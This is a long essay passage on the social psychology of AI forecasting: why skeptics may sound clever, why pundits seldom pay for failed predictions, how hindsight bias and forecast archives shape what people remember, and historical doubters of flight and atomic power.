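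This doesn't contradict Amabile, whose harsh reviewers were also less likeable. Speakers who sound clever this way are liked less, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what they want. A conference organiser might tolerate a disagreeable speaker for an hour, but a colleague who shares an office with one might not. Cynics do not seem to gain authority by appearing intelligent. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren, 2024) found that they want power more than other people do but seldom get it.

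What counts as bad news also depends on the listener. A forecast that AI progress will stall is bad news for an investor in AI chips but a relief to a translator who is afraid of losing work. If people dislike whoever brings them unwelcome forecasts, the investor will resent the skeptic, while the translator will resent the optimist who predicts rapid progress.

Praise can also make a speaker seem intelligent to the person being praised. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* describes an experiment in which participants thought a computer that flattered them was as smart as one that gave accurate evaluations, even though they had been told that the flattering computer had no way of evaluating anything. Amabile's students, by contrast, were reading praise of somebody else's book. An engineer at an AI company who hears that AI will soon transform science is hearing praise of her own work, and may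 well find the speaker perceptive. Her boss might be less impressed. *Poisoned Praise* proposes that powerful people discount compliments from subordinates and may think worse of whoever gives them.

### From book reviews to AI forecasts

Some AI commentary closely resembles Amabile's experiment. When Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy", readers in July 2025 could not yet know who was right. Amabile's results suggest that some of them would have thought the dismissal more intelligent than the forecast. But Marcus was a scientist and Schmidt a former technology executive, so even if readers did think so, tone might have had little to do with it.

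Events can refute a prediction that AI progress will stall, but nobody can prove that a reviewer was wrong to dislike a novel. The students in Amabile's experiments never learned how good the books were, so her results concern what a skeptic gains at first, not what happens after a failed prediction. Listeners who had decided that a forecaster was brilliant might excuse the failure, or they might think someone so brilliant had no excuse.

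A bigger difficulty is that some predictions of rapid AI progress, such as Christiano's warning of an AI takeover, are as gloomy as any prediction that progress will stall. If harshness makes people sound intelligent, it should help Christiano as much as it helps a skeptic who calls AI a dud, and it would be the hopeful optimists who sound superficial. Predictions of a stall can also be cheerful, as when a teacher assures her colleagues that AI will never be able to do their jobs.

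So the effect favours skeptics only if listeners respond to something narrower than pessimism, plausibly suspicion of other people's claims. Stavrova and Ehlebracht described their first cynic as someone who scrutinizes the motives behind apparently selfless acts, and a skeptic who says that AI companies exaggerate to raise money fits that description well. Someone who fears AI has to accept much of what the companies say about its future power, and might therefore seem gullible to the same listener, however grim the forecast. But a thorough cynic might also expect the companies to build something dangerous because it is profitable, since a low opinion of people doesn't determine how powerful AI will become.

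An experiment could separate these possibilities. Participants would read equally confident and precise forecasts from the same fictional expert in four versions: rapid progress with hope, rapid progress with fear, a stall with scorn, and a stall with regret. They would rate the expert's intelligence and say whether they would invite the expert to speak. Some would then learn that the forecast had failed and rate the expert again. The first ratings would measure the immediate gain from each kind of forecast, and the change in ratings would measure the penalty for being wrong. Amabile's method provides a version of the first measurement but doesn't measure the penalty.

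### Criticism of AI as a status signal

Among academics and artists, criticizing AI may raise a person's standing for reasons that have little to do with seeming clever. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue that LLMs threaten both the income and the status of people who make a living from their knowledge or creativity. They say this makes people anxious and angry, so they want arguments against AI and become less choosy about their quality. Commentators who supply those arguments gain attention and influence.

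Kumar and colleagues also argue that people whose jobs are safe have social reasons to criticize AI. Once criticism is the common view in a social circle, repeating it signals moral seriousness and solidarity. Anyone who disagrees risks a pile-on, and anyone who repeats the criticism more loudly may rise in the group's esteem. Kumar and colleagues allow that some of this is reasonable, since it often makes sense to adopt the views of people one respects. They also say that incentives distort the forecasts of AI company leaders, and that explaining why critics hold a view does not refute it.

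They argue from what they have seen in universities and do not measure how academics regard colleagues who criticize or defend AI. Their account is plausible, but academics may instead oppose AI because they have seen its effects on teaching firsthand, and their colleagues may agree with them for the same reason.

Amabile's harsh reviewers seemed clever but unkind. If Kumar and colleagues are right, a harsh critic of AI can seem both clever and good to a group that regards opposition to AI as a moral duty. A wrong prediction that AI progress would stall might then do the critic little harm, because the audience had valued it mainly as a sign of loyalty. Enthusiasm could work the same way at an AI company, where a bold forecast might show commitment to the project.

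The essay, though, examines the criticisms that LLMs are unreliable, that they damage the environment and that their makers stole the work they trained them on. These are not stall calls, since a person could believe all of them and still expect rapid progress. But the essay does describe a circle in which a stall call would be welcome and doubts about AI's abilities can pass without much scrutiny. Even Kumar and colleagues, who were defending LLMs against weak objections, conceded that the models on their own were "incapable of cutting-edge research or writing". They may have meant only research in the arts and humanities, which they had just been discussing. If they meant research in general, the claim was no longer true by the end of the year.

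## Why do pundits seldom pay for failed forecasts?

In politics and economics, a failed forecast often doesn't take away any standing a skeptic gained by sounding clever, though it should. The best-known evidence comes from a study unrelated to AI.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), tested people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *The guessing game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with him. An essay he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), puts the number of predictions at about 28,000. The figures probably describe the same data, since experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, and three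 ratings on 28,000 questions would make about 84,000.

Experts might be asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or somewhere between. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock checked whether outcomes the experts rated 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and whether they gave high ratings to what happened and low ones to what didn't. The average expert barely beat a guesser who gave each outcome one chance in three, and did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Statistical models beat everyone. Tetlock told a radio show that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). The experts did outperform a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which people who quote the study tend to leave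 out.

Tetlock found that better and worse forecasters differed mainly in how they thought. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea and were quick to call an outcome certain or impossible, and foxes, who drew on many ideas, hedged, and forecast better. Tetlock calculated that when events surprised them, foxes shifted their opinions 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%.

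More famous experts tended to be worse forecasters. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the one consistent difference between good and bad forecasters, though Collins says it was style of thinking. The published correlations are modest. Experts who weighed both sides of an argument tended to be less overconfident (0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation means that thinking style accounts for only about 8% of the variation in exposure, and it links fame to thinking style, not directly to accuracy. But Tetlock also reported, in a passage Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock thought the cause ran both ways, since overconfident people are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

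These findings don't show which side is wrong about AI. Someone certain that larger models will lead to AGI can be as much of a hedgehog as someone certain that LLMs will never reason. The simple rule that beat the experts, predicting "more of the same", would not favour skeptics either, because scores on most AI tests have been rising. The economist Bryan Caplan has also objected that guessing looked better than it should have because Tetlock's questions were hard and left out absurd answers.

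Tetlock's study also gives only indirect evidence about whether audiences punish pundits for their mistakes. He kept his experts anonymous, so nobody could think less of them for their answers, and he did not track their careers after public mistakes. He did show that poor forecasters can be famous, which would be surprising if audiences punished errors strictly.

### How a failed forecast gets away

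If a commentator says that AI "might soon run out of steam", the wording makes it difficult for listeners to establish that she was wrong and hold it against her. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. "Run out of steam" could mean that test scores stop rising, that they rise more slowly, or that customers lose interest.

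She has also given no date. Scott Alexander's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama* (2022) treats the 16th-century astrologer Nostradamus as the master of this method. Nostradamus wrote 942 obscure, undated verses, out of order, so that after any striking event his admirers could find one that seemed to fit. People who defend an undated forecast can likewise wait for an event that fits it, and until then they can say the forecast is early rather than wrong.

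Stating probabilities would help somewhat in holding pundits to account, but a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* compares an expert who thought a pandemic 10% likely with another who thought it 70% likely. If no pandemic comes, the second expert should be surprised, but his forecast is still defensible. Forecasters like these have to be judged on a long run of forecasts, which requires somebody to keep a record.

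Few people keep track of pundits' predictions. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, relayed a reporter's account of a large media company in Washington that had abandoned a project to do so, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson had met similar indifference when he pitched companies on prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the method was cheap and accurate, but still didn't want it. Forecasters' memories are no substitute for a record, since many of Tetlock's experts later believed they had given higher odds to what happened than they really had.

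Sometimes people know that a forecast is worthless and use it anyway. During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, warned his superiors that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were no good. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

Hanson's explanation is that audiences want things other than accuracy from a pundit. They want entertainment, something clever to repeat, and an association with an impressive person who holds a recognizable position. In a New Yorker passage quoted in *Everyone's an Expert*, the critic Louis Menand made the related point that he thought most pundits sold "solidarity" goods, meaning analysis that makes their own side feel good, with the prediction added as "an exclamation point". If that is right, a failed prediction does a pundit little damage because the audience never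 relied on it.

Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs usually belong to a movement whose members will defend them when a forecast fails. The defenders might argue that the event will still happen soon, or that the forecast was "the right mistake", as when someone overestimates a hostile country's weapons to be safe. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for such defences, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Many of his experts also pleaded that their own failed forecasts had nearly come true, but almost none accepted that excuse for a rival.

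Finally, the producers who decide which pundits to invite back seem to prefer confident ones. Tetlock asked Knowledge at Wharton's listeners to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, and the other thinks things will probably stay much as they are but isn't sure. The producer picks the first. In *Clear, confident and wrong*, Gardner compares two real forecasters. In December 2007, Charles Payne of Wall Street Strategies confidently forecast a splendid second half of 2008, but the financial crisis came instead. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, offered a tentative forecast on another occasion and was much duller to listen to. Tetlock said producers also like to set one hedgehog against another, and a guest who fills one side of a debate can be useful to them however often he is wrong. Zucker argues, plausibly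 but without measuring it, that social media has strengthened the preference for confidence because algorithms respond to an audience faster than producers could.

### When advisers turn out to be wrong

Audiences can punish errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An invented adviser then gave an estimate. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time.

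Confident advisers earned an average credibility rating of 4.00 when they were right and 2.23 when they were wrong, while hesitant advisers earned 3.67 and 2.84. Confidence therefore raised an adviser's rating by 0.33 points if she was right and lowered it by 0.61 if she was wrong. To maximize her rating, she should have sounded confident only when she thought she had at least a 65% chance of being right. This gave advisers a real reason not to bluff, but even those who had been wrong moved people about halfway towards their estimates.

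The deterrent depended on people getting information about accuracy for free. In a second experiment, with 377 people, one group learned how accurate the adviser was, another didn't, and a third could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery. Participants who didn't find out thought confident advisers were more credible than hesitant ones. They moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates and 60% of the way towards hesitant advisers' estimates. Because they couldn't tell whether the advice was right, its accuracy made no difference.

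The people who had to pay for the information are most like a pundit's audience, who would have to spend an hour looking up old articles. They bought it only 22% of the times they could have. With a hesitant adviser, 53% of them checked at least once, compared with 35% with a confident one. Confidence therefore protected advisers in a way that can't be seen from the ratings alone, because it made people less likely to look for the errors that would have hurt a confident adviser most.

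The experimental setting was very different from AI forecasting. Participants had no loyalty to the advisers, and they got feedback within moments instead of years. The wrong advisers also guessed sometimes too heavy and sometimes too light, so the experiments can't show whether audiences are harder on people who expect too much or on people who expect too little.

*Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020) starts from an earlier finding that a forecaster loses more credibility when an event she called "unlikely" occurs than when she had given it a "10–30% likelihood". People tend to read "unlikely" as about 20%, so such events should happen about one time in five, and a single occurrence does not by itself make the forecast a mistake. Jenkins and Harris argue that the forecast seems wrong because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening.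 Their 2018 poster on the research reports the same effect for high probabilities, where it was larger.

Two people who give an event the same odds could therefore be judged differently. If a skeptic says AI is unlikely to prove a famous theorem this year and an optimist says there is a small chance it will, both might mean 20%. If AI then proves the theorem, the skeptic will probably look more mistaken. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with forecasts about AI, but skeptics would face this penalty because they tend to say what AI won't do.

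People do hold failed forecasts against strangers, sometimes too much, when they can see the result. In a laboratory experiment, the economist Debrah Meloso and two colleagues found that people who rated forecasters overreacted to whether a forecast had come true, apparently because they mistook accuracy for honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, in theory, forecasters like these have a reason to shade their reports. The overreaction weakened that reason, so the raters got better information.

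### Remembered for the hit

A forecaster can also survive many misses with one spectacular success. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a Wall Street Journal survey. The analyst who correctly called the most extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts, according to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

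An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 careful forecasters each correctly predict an extreme quarter 5% of the time. Ten reckless ones do so 40% of the time, but only because they predict something extreme in 40% of all quarters. When an extreme quarter comes, about two careful forecasters and four reckless ones will have predicted it, so the reckless ones make up two-thirds of those who got it right, though they are only a fifth of all the forecasters. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to what they have just noticed make more extreme predictions, and warns that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to a series of cranks.

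Sung Won Sohn, one of the survey's successes, predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell concludes that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That seems too strong for AI. He was studying inflation and interest rates, where luck plays a large part, and he grants that the winner of a foot race really is fast. Some measures of AI progress have risen so steadily that luck would be a poor explanation for a long run of good forecasts about them. A single famous hit deserves more suspicion. Someone who foresaw ChatGPT's success may have been predicting an AI breakthrough every year, and someone who correctly calls a crash in AI shares may have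 been calling one every quarter. In either case, the hit can keep people listening to the forecaster for years, even when other calls fail.

### Which side escapes more easily?

Skeptics seem to have the advantage on deadlines, since many of their forecasts have none. Someone who says that LLMs are close to their limits can repeat the claim with each new model, conceding that this one is better but insisting that the next will not be. Checking the claim also takes work, because a reader would have to know how earlier models performed and what the limit was supposed to be. Since people in the experiment by Sah and colleagues rarely gave up a lottery ticket to check an adviser, few readers will do that much research on a columnist.

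But this advantage comes from not giving a date, and optimists make undated claims too. "AGI is coming soon" is as hard to disprove as "not yet". Loose definitions can help optimists even when there is a date, because someone can usually find an AI system that meets some version of the term. Alexander warns forecasters against saying that any extreme category of thing won't happen, since opponents will stretch the definition until it has. A skeptic who says there will be no AGI by 2027, for example, may have to argue with people who think it has already arrived.

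The riskiest prediction is that AI will never perform a specific task, because it can be proved wrong in an afternoon. Alexander thought that news coverage made the skeptics' position close to hopeless. Writing in September 2022, he imagined that people had predicted 50 huge AI advances over the next ten years and that only one arrived. The other 49 would not make headlines. Gary Marcus, he said, ought to count that result as a victory, but everyone would talk about the one advance and laugh at Marcus for having denied the power of AI.

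If each of the 50 advances has an independent 2% chance of occurring, even a perfectly calibrated skeptic has a 64% chance of being embarrassed by at least one. Alexander was partly generalizing from his own experience, having received angry emails for years over an essay about Donald Trump. He also expected AI to make many huge advances, and it has, so we can't tell from the past four years how people would treat a skeptic who was right 49 times out of 50.

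His argument seems to conflict with his volcano essay, in which the people who always said "no" were promoted. Both can be true because the two audiences notice different errors. The queen in the essay noticed every false alarm. Newspaper readers never have to review a year when little happened, and they hear about AI mainly when it does something new. Online followers are more like the newspaper readers, while a funding committee that reviews its grants on schedule is more like the queen and would notice an optimist's missed deadline.

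Denrell offers a similar case from music. People who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone could have known, but others dug up their remarks once the doubts had proved wrong. Presumably nobody looked for the equally sensible remarks of people who doubted singers that later failed.

Producers' taste for upheaval doesn't clearly favour optimists or skeptics, since predictions that AI will transform the economy and predictions that the whole industry is about to collapse are both dramatic. It works against guests who expect fairly steady progress and aren't sure how long it will last.

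How a particular forecast was phrased, then, probably matters more than which side made it. If AI had solved only a few minor mathematics problems by the end of 2026, Schmidt could have called them the great advances he had forecast, or asked for more time, while Marcus would have been left arguing about what "great" meant.

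## Which old AI forecasts do people remember?

A wrong forecast can hurt its author only while people remember it, and memory changes once people know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it. This bias could help AI skeptics. Someone who thought a machine would never prove a famous theorem may, after one does, remember having thought it fairly likely.

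### Misremembering what one expected

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, though for most of them this was false. In one group, students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those also told that the British won gave it 57%. The extra sentence raised the probability students gave to the outcome it named in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

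Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. This made little difference, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025.

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well people remembered their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given, and then to say which events had happened.

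About three-quarters of the students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they recalled their predictions after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to recall giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not far from chance.

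This difference could favor skeptics, because a skeptic who wrongly predicts a stall is doubting something that then happens, while an optimist who wrongly predicts rapid progress is expecting something that doesn't. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the students' typical answers. On those lines, someone who gave 20% to an event that then happened would recall having said about 61%, and someone who gave 80% to an event that never happened would recall about 57%. If people's memories of AI forecasts changed in the same way, the skeptic would remember having expected the breakthrough, while the optimist would remember having been less sure of one but still thinking it more likely than not.

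None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, so that is an inference. Fischhoff and Beyth also suspected that the effect was weak for non-events partly because observers of the trips remarked more on what didn't happen than on what did.

### Private doubts and public ones

Hindsight bias can make people forget their past doubts, most easily those they never wrote down. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in public, so anyone can check what he said. If Todd is right that almost everyone underestimated recent progress, many of the people now judging Marcus shared his doubts to some degree. Those who have forgotten this will think him unusually foolish, though he may only have been blunter than they were. Fischhoff made a similar point about decision makers who are caught out, whose misfortune can look like "incompetence, folly, or worse" to a critic who knows the outcome. So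 the bias could protect people who doubted AI privately and add to the penalty for those who did so in print.

The bias could also help explain why forecasters repeat their mistakes. Fischhoff and Beyth imagined someone who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and recalls having said 50%. He concludes that he more or less knew it was coming but wasn't ready, so he doesn't look for faults in his judgment. Similarly, a skeptic who has forgotten how far the last few AI models exceeded his expectations could sincerely predict again that progress will stall.

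Warning people doesn't seem to help much. A chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes an experiment in which people learned about the bias, tried to compensate for it and failed. The chapter also describes asking several intelligence analysts to recall numerical estimates they had made. Their answers leaned toward the same bias, though the chapter acknowledges that the results were not clear-cut.

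When a machine proves a theorem, we learn something about how hard the theorem was for machines, and we may reasonably conclude that success was more likely than it had seemed. But it is a mistake to believe that we thought so before the proof.

People also remember the past selectively. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) traces the bias partly to a tendency to remember information that fits what one now knows to be true. People who retell old forecasts have another reason to be selective, because some forecasts make better stories. A missed deadline makes a good one, in which an eminent scientist promised a thinking machine by a certain year and it didn't arrive. A skeptical forecast that proved wrong often makes a weaker story, because once a computer can do something routinely, few people wonder who said it couldn't.

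Breakthroughs get more news coverage than predicted dates that pass without one, so people may remember skeptics' failed forecasts longer than optimists'. Collections of failed forecasts offer a rough check on this.

### What the collectors keep

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website that held 37 forecasts in July 2026, the oldest from 1958. Its preface says the site is not meant to ridicule, although its web address plays on the story of the boy who cried wolf. None of the first 18 entries, which run from 1958 to 2017, predicted that AI progress would stall. Seventeen predicted rapid progress, and the site marks them as falsified. The other, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has until 2033 to come true.

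The rules of The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions tend to exclude skeptical forecasts. Its *Methodology & scope* requires an entry to concern the arrival of AGI or something similar, or severe effects on jobs or society, and to name a year or a short window. A claim that AI will never write a good novel fails both tests. A forecast that AGI would not arrive before a given year might pass them, but skeptics don't often make forecasts in that form.

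The site is less strict about dates when an optimist doesn't give one. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The site assigns this forecast a 2021 deadline and marks it wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online timeline of 23 failed forecasts, also includes it but warns that "near future" is hard to test.

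The AI Forecast Ledger has the broader aim of grading the loudest public predictions about AI. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 4, 2026. All four misses were rapid-progress calls, including Hinton's about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only hit was also a rapid-progress call, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The Ledger lists it under the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Christiano, and has no separate entry for anyone who doubted it. The Ledger has no failed stall calls. The nearest thing to a stall call is the computer scientist Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is a decade away, which is still open and predicts slower progress rather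 than none.

Someone who learned about AI forecasting only from these two sites would think that only enthusiasts had been wrong. This doesn't prove that the collectors favor skeptics, since forecasts with dates are easier to grade.

People who collect old AI forecasts could include skeptical ones. The annual State of AI Report tallies every forecast its writers have made since 2018. They count 53% of the 59 graded so far as correct, including one that the chip designer Nvidia would not complete its purchase of another chip company, Arm. The writers grade themselves, which is a weakness, but they can't choose afterwards which forecasts to include. A small wiki's discussion page, *Talk:AI predictions*, has a heading for skeptics and lists three articles by Marcus, starting with "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" from March 2022.

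### The quotation Minsky denied

One of the Archive's entries may be false. In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The Archive lists this as a failed prediction and doesn't mention that Minsky denied having made it. (A longer version of the timeline from Keenable does.)

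In a review of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) collected the reasons to doubt that Minsky made the statement. According to two histories of AI, Minsky vehemently denied it when it appeared and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that nobody had ever demonstrated the robot, Shakey, for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

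But Minsky's memory may not be reliable either. He later said that he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who joked that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing the joke before 1981, when the three-to-eight-year forecast had already failed. Minsky's claim could reflect hindsight bias, or it could be true. Muehlhauser was also still looking for a copy of the rebuttal.

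Minsky's best-known forecast, of a machine that could grease a car and play office politics, may be invented or distorted. The quotation is believable because nobody disputes that he made other optimistic forecasts, including one in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. People are therefore right to remember him as an optimist, even if the quotation is inaccurate. It makes a better story than the 1967 forecast because it has a shorter deadline and lists specific things the machine would do.

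### How optimistic were the early researchers?

Muehlhauser concluded that there was a great deal of hype between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Even Herbert Simon's famous forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do came with a seldom-quoted passage about the jobs in which humans would keep an advantage.

The best evidence that experts were not uniformly optimistic is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Nearly three-quarters therefore did not expect it before 1992. The survey came near the end of the period of hype, so opinion may have been more optimistic ten years earlier, and it did not measure how confident respondents were.

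There were prominent doubters earlier too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that launched the field, but in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

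Few people now quote Pierce on AI, perhaps partly because doubters wrote less about the subject. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained nothing about how soon human-level AI would arrive. He thought it possible that most early AI scientists were more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less motivation to write about their views. If so, the surviving record made the field look more optimistic than it was, even before anyone compiled lists of old forecasts.

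AI researchers remembered the failed optimistic forecasts well, and this changed what they said. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The term "AI winter" came from AI researchers, who used it in 1984, near the peak of a new boom, to warn one another about raising expectations too high. This is some evidence that failed forecasts of rapid progress can influence a field for a decade or more. It doesn't show that failed forecasts of a stall would have had less influence, because there were few to remember in those years.

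### Always twenty years away

People also commonly remember experts as always saying that human-level AI was about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 95 forecasts that gave a date, the earliest from the 1950s. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They called the expert figures weak evidence of a real preference for that range. It was the most common choice, but about two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside it, and experts often differed by 50 years.

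Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the pattern. A forecaster who says "20 years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

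Their best-known finding, that experts' forecasts resembled everyone else's, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about whether a forecast relied on expert authority as showing whether the forecaster was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the Life journalist, seems to have counted as an expert. When Armstrong redid the analysis, the "20 years away" pattern remained, but it was strongest among people who had chosen to work specifically on AGI. Of their forecasts, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

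The sample has problems that correcting the spreadsheet cannot fix. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. Armstrong and Sotala also reduced each survey to its median date, so the 67 scientists surveyed in 1972 would count no more than a single enthusiast.

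### Doubts that stay famous

People remember some failed skeptical predictions very well. Armstrong and Sotala's paper is mostly about people who expected AI too soon, but one section opens with a remark attributed to a Boeing engineer about the 247, a plane that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." The paper doesn't name the engineer or cite a source. As with Minsky's supposed forecast, a memorable enough line can apparently circulate for decades without firm evidence that anyone said it.

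The engineer's remark is memorable for the same reasons as a missed deadline. It is short and absolute, and anyone who has boarded an airliner can see that it was wrong. A forecast of "diminishing returns" has none of these qualities. If these qualities make people remember a forecast, then skeptics who say "never" about something concrete risk lasting ridicule as much as optimists who name a year.

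The best-remembered early doubter of AI is probably the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965. Keenable's shorter timeline includes him as an example of someone who was too pessimistic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his criticism as one of five predictions, alongside the hopes of the Dartmouth conference. In a talk, Armstrong summed up Dreyfus as claiming that AI had nearly reached its limit.

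Whether Dreyfus's forecast of a stall failed depends on how one reads him. Muehlhauser noticed that Dreyfus often said something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the kinds of program that people wrote in the 1960s. Read literally, Dreyfus was badly wrong, but Muehlhauser thought he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, about what he seems to have meant. Some histories treat Dreyfus as ill-informed, while others treat him as a critic whom the field should have heeded. Muehlhauser had expected to agree with the first group until he read Dreyfus's report. He guessed that he would have found it compelling in 1965 too, but admitted that he could never know, because he read it knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

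## What happened to people who dismissed new technologies?

Dismissals of older technologies such as airplanes, moon rockets and the internet are easier to judge than Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about AI, because enough time has passed to see what the doubters got wrong and how most of their careers turned out. In eight well-documented cases, people mocked the dismissals for years or decades, but the doubters' careers mostly continued.

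### Three eminent scientists

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine, and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". Part of his argument, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, was that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so a design that flies as a toy may not fly at full size. According to Today in Science History, he returned to the subject in The Independent on October 22, 1903. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later.

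Newcomb reprinted the essay anyway, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). It treats as all but proven that people could not fly long distances with "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force." By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles, though few people had seen them do it. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later opened with Newcomb's verdict, to contrast it with a pilot's flight across much of the country in 1911. But Newcomb had died in 1909, eminent enough for President Taft to attend his funeral.

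On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from transforming atoms were "the merest moonshine", as Nature reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Another version of his remark referred only to what was possible with the means and knowledge of the time. The cable the Otago Daily Times printed as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) had no such limit.

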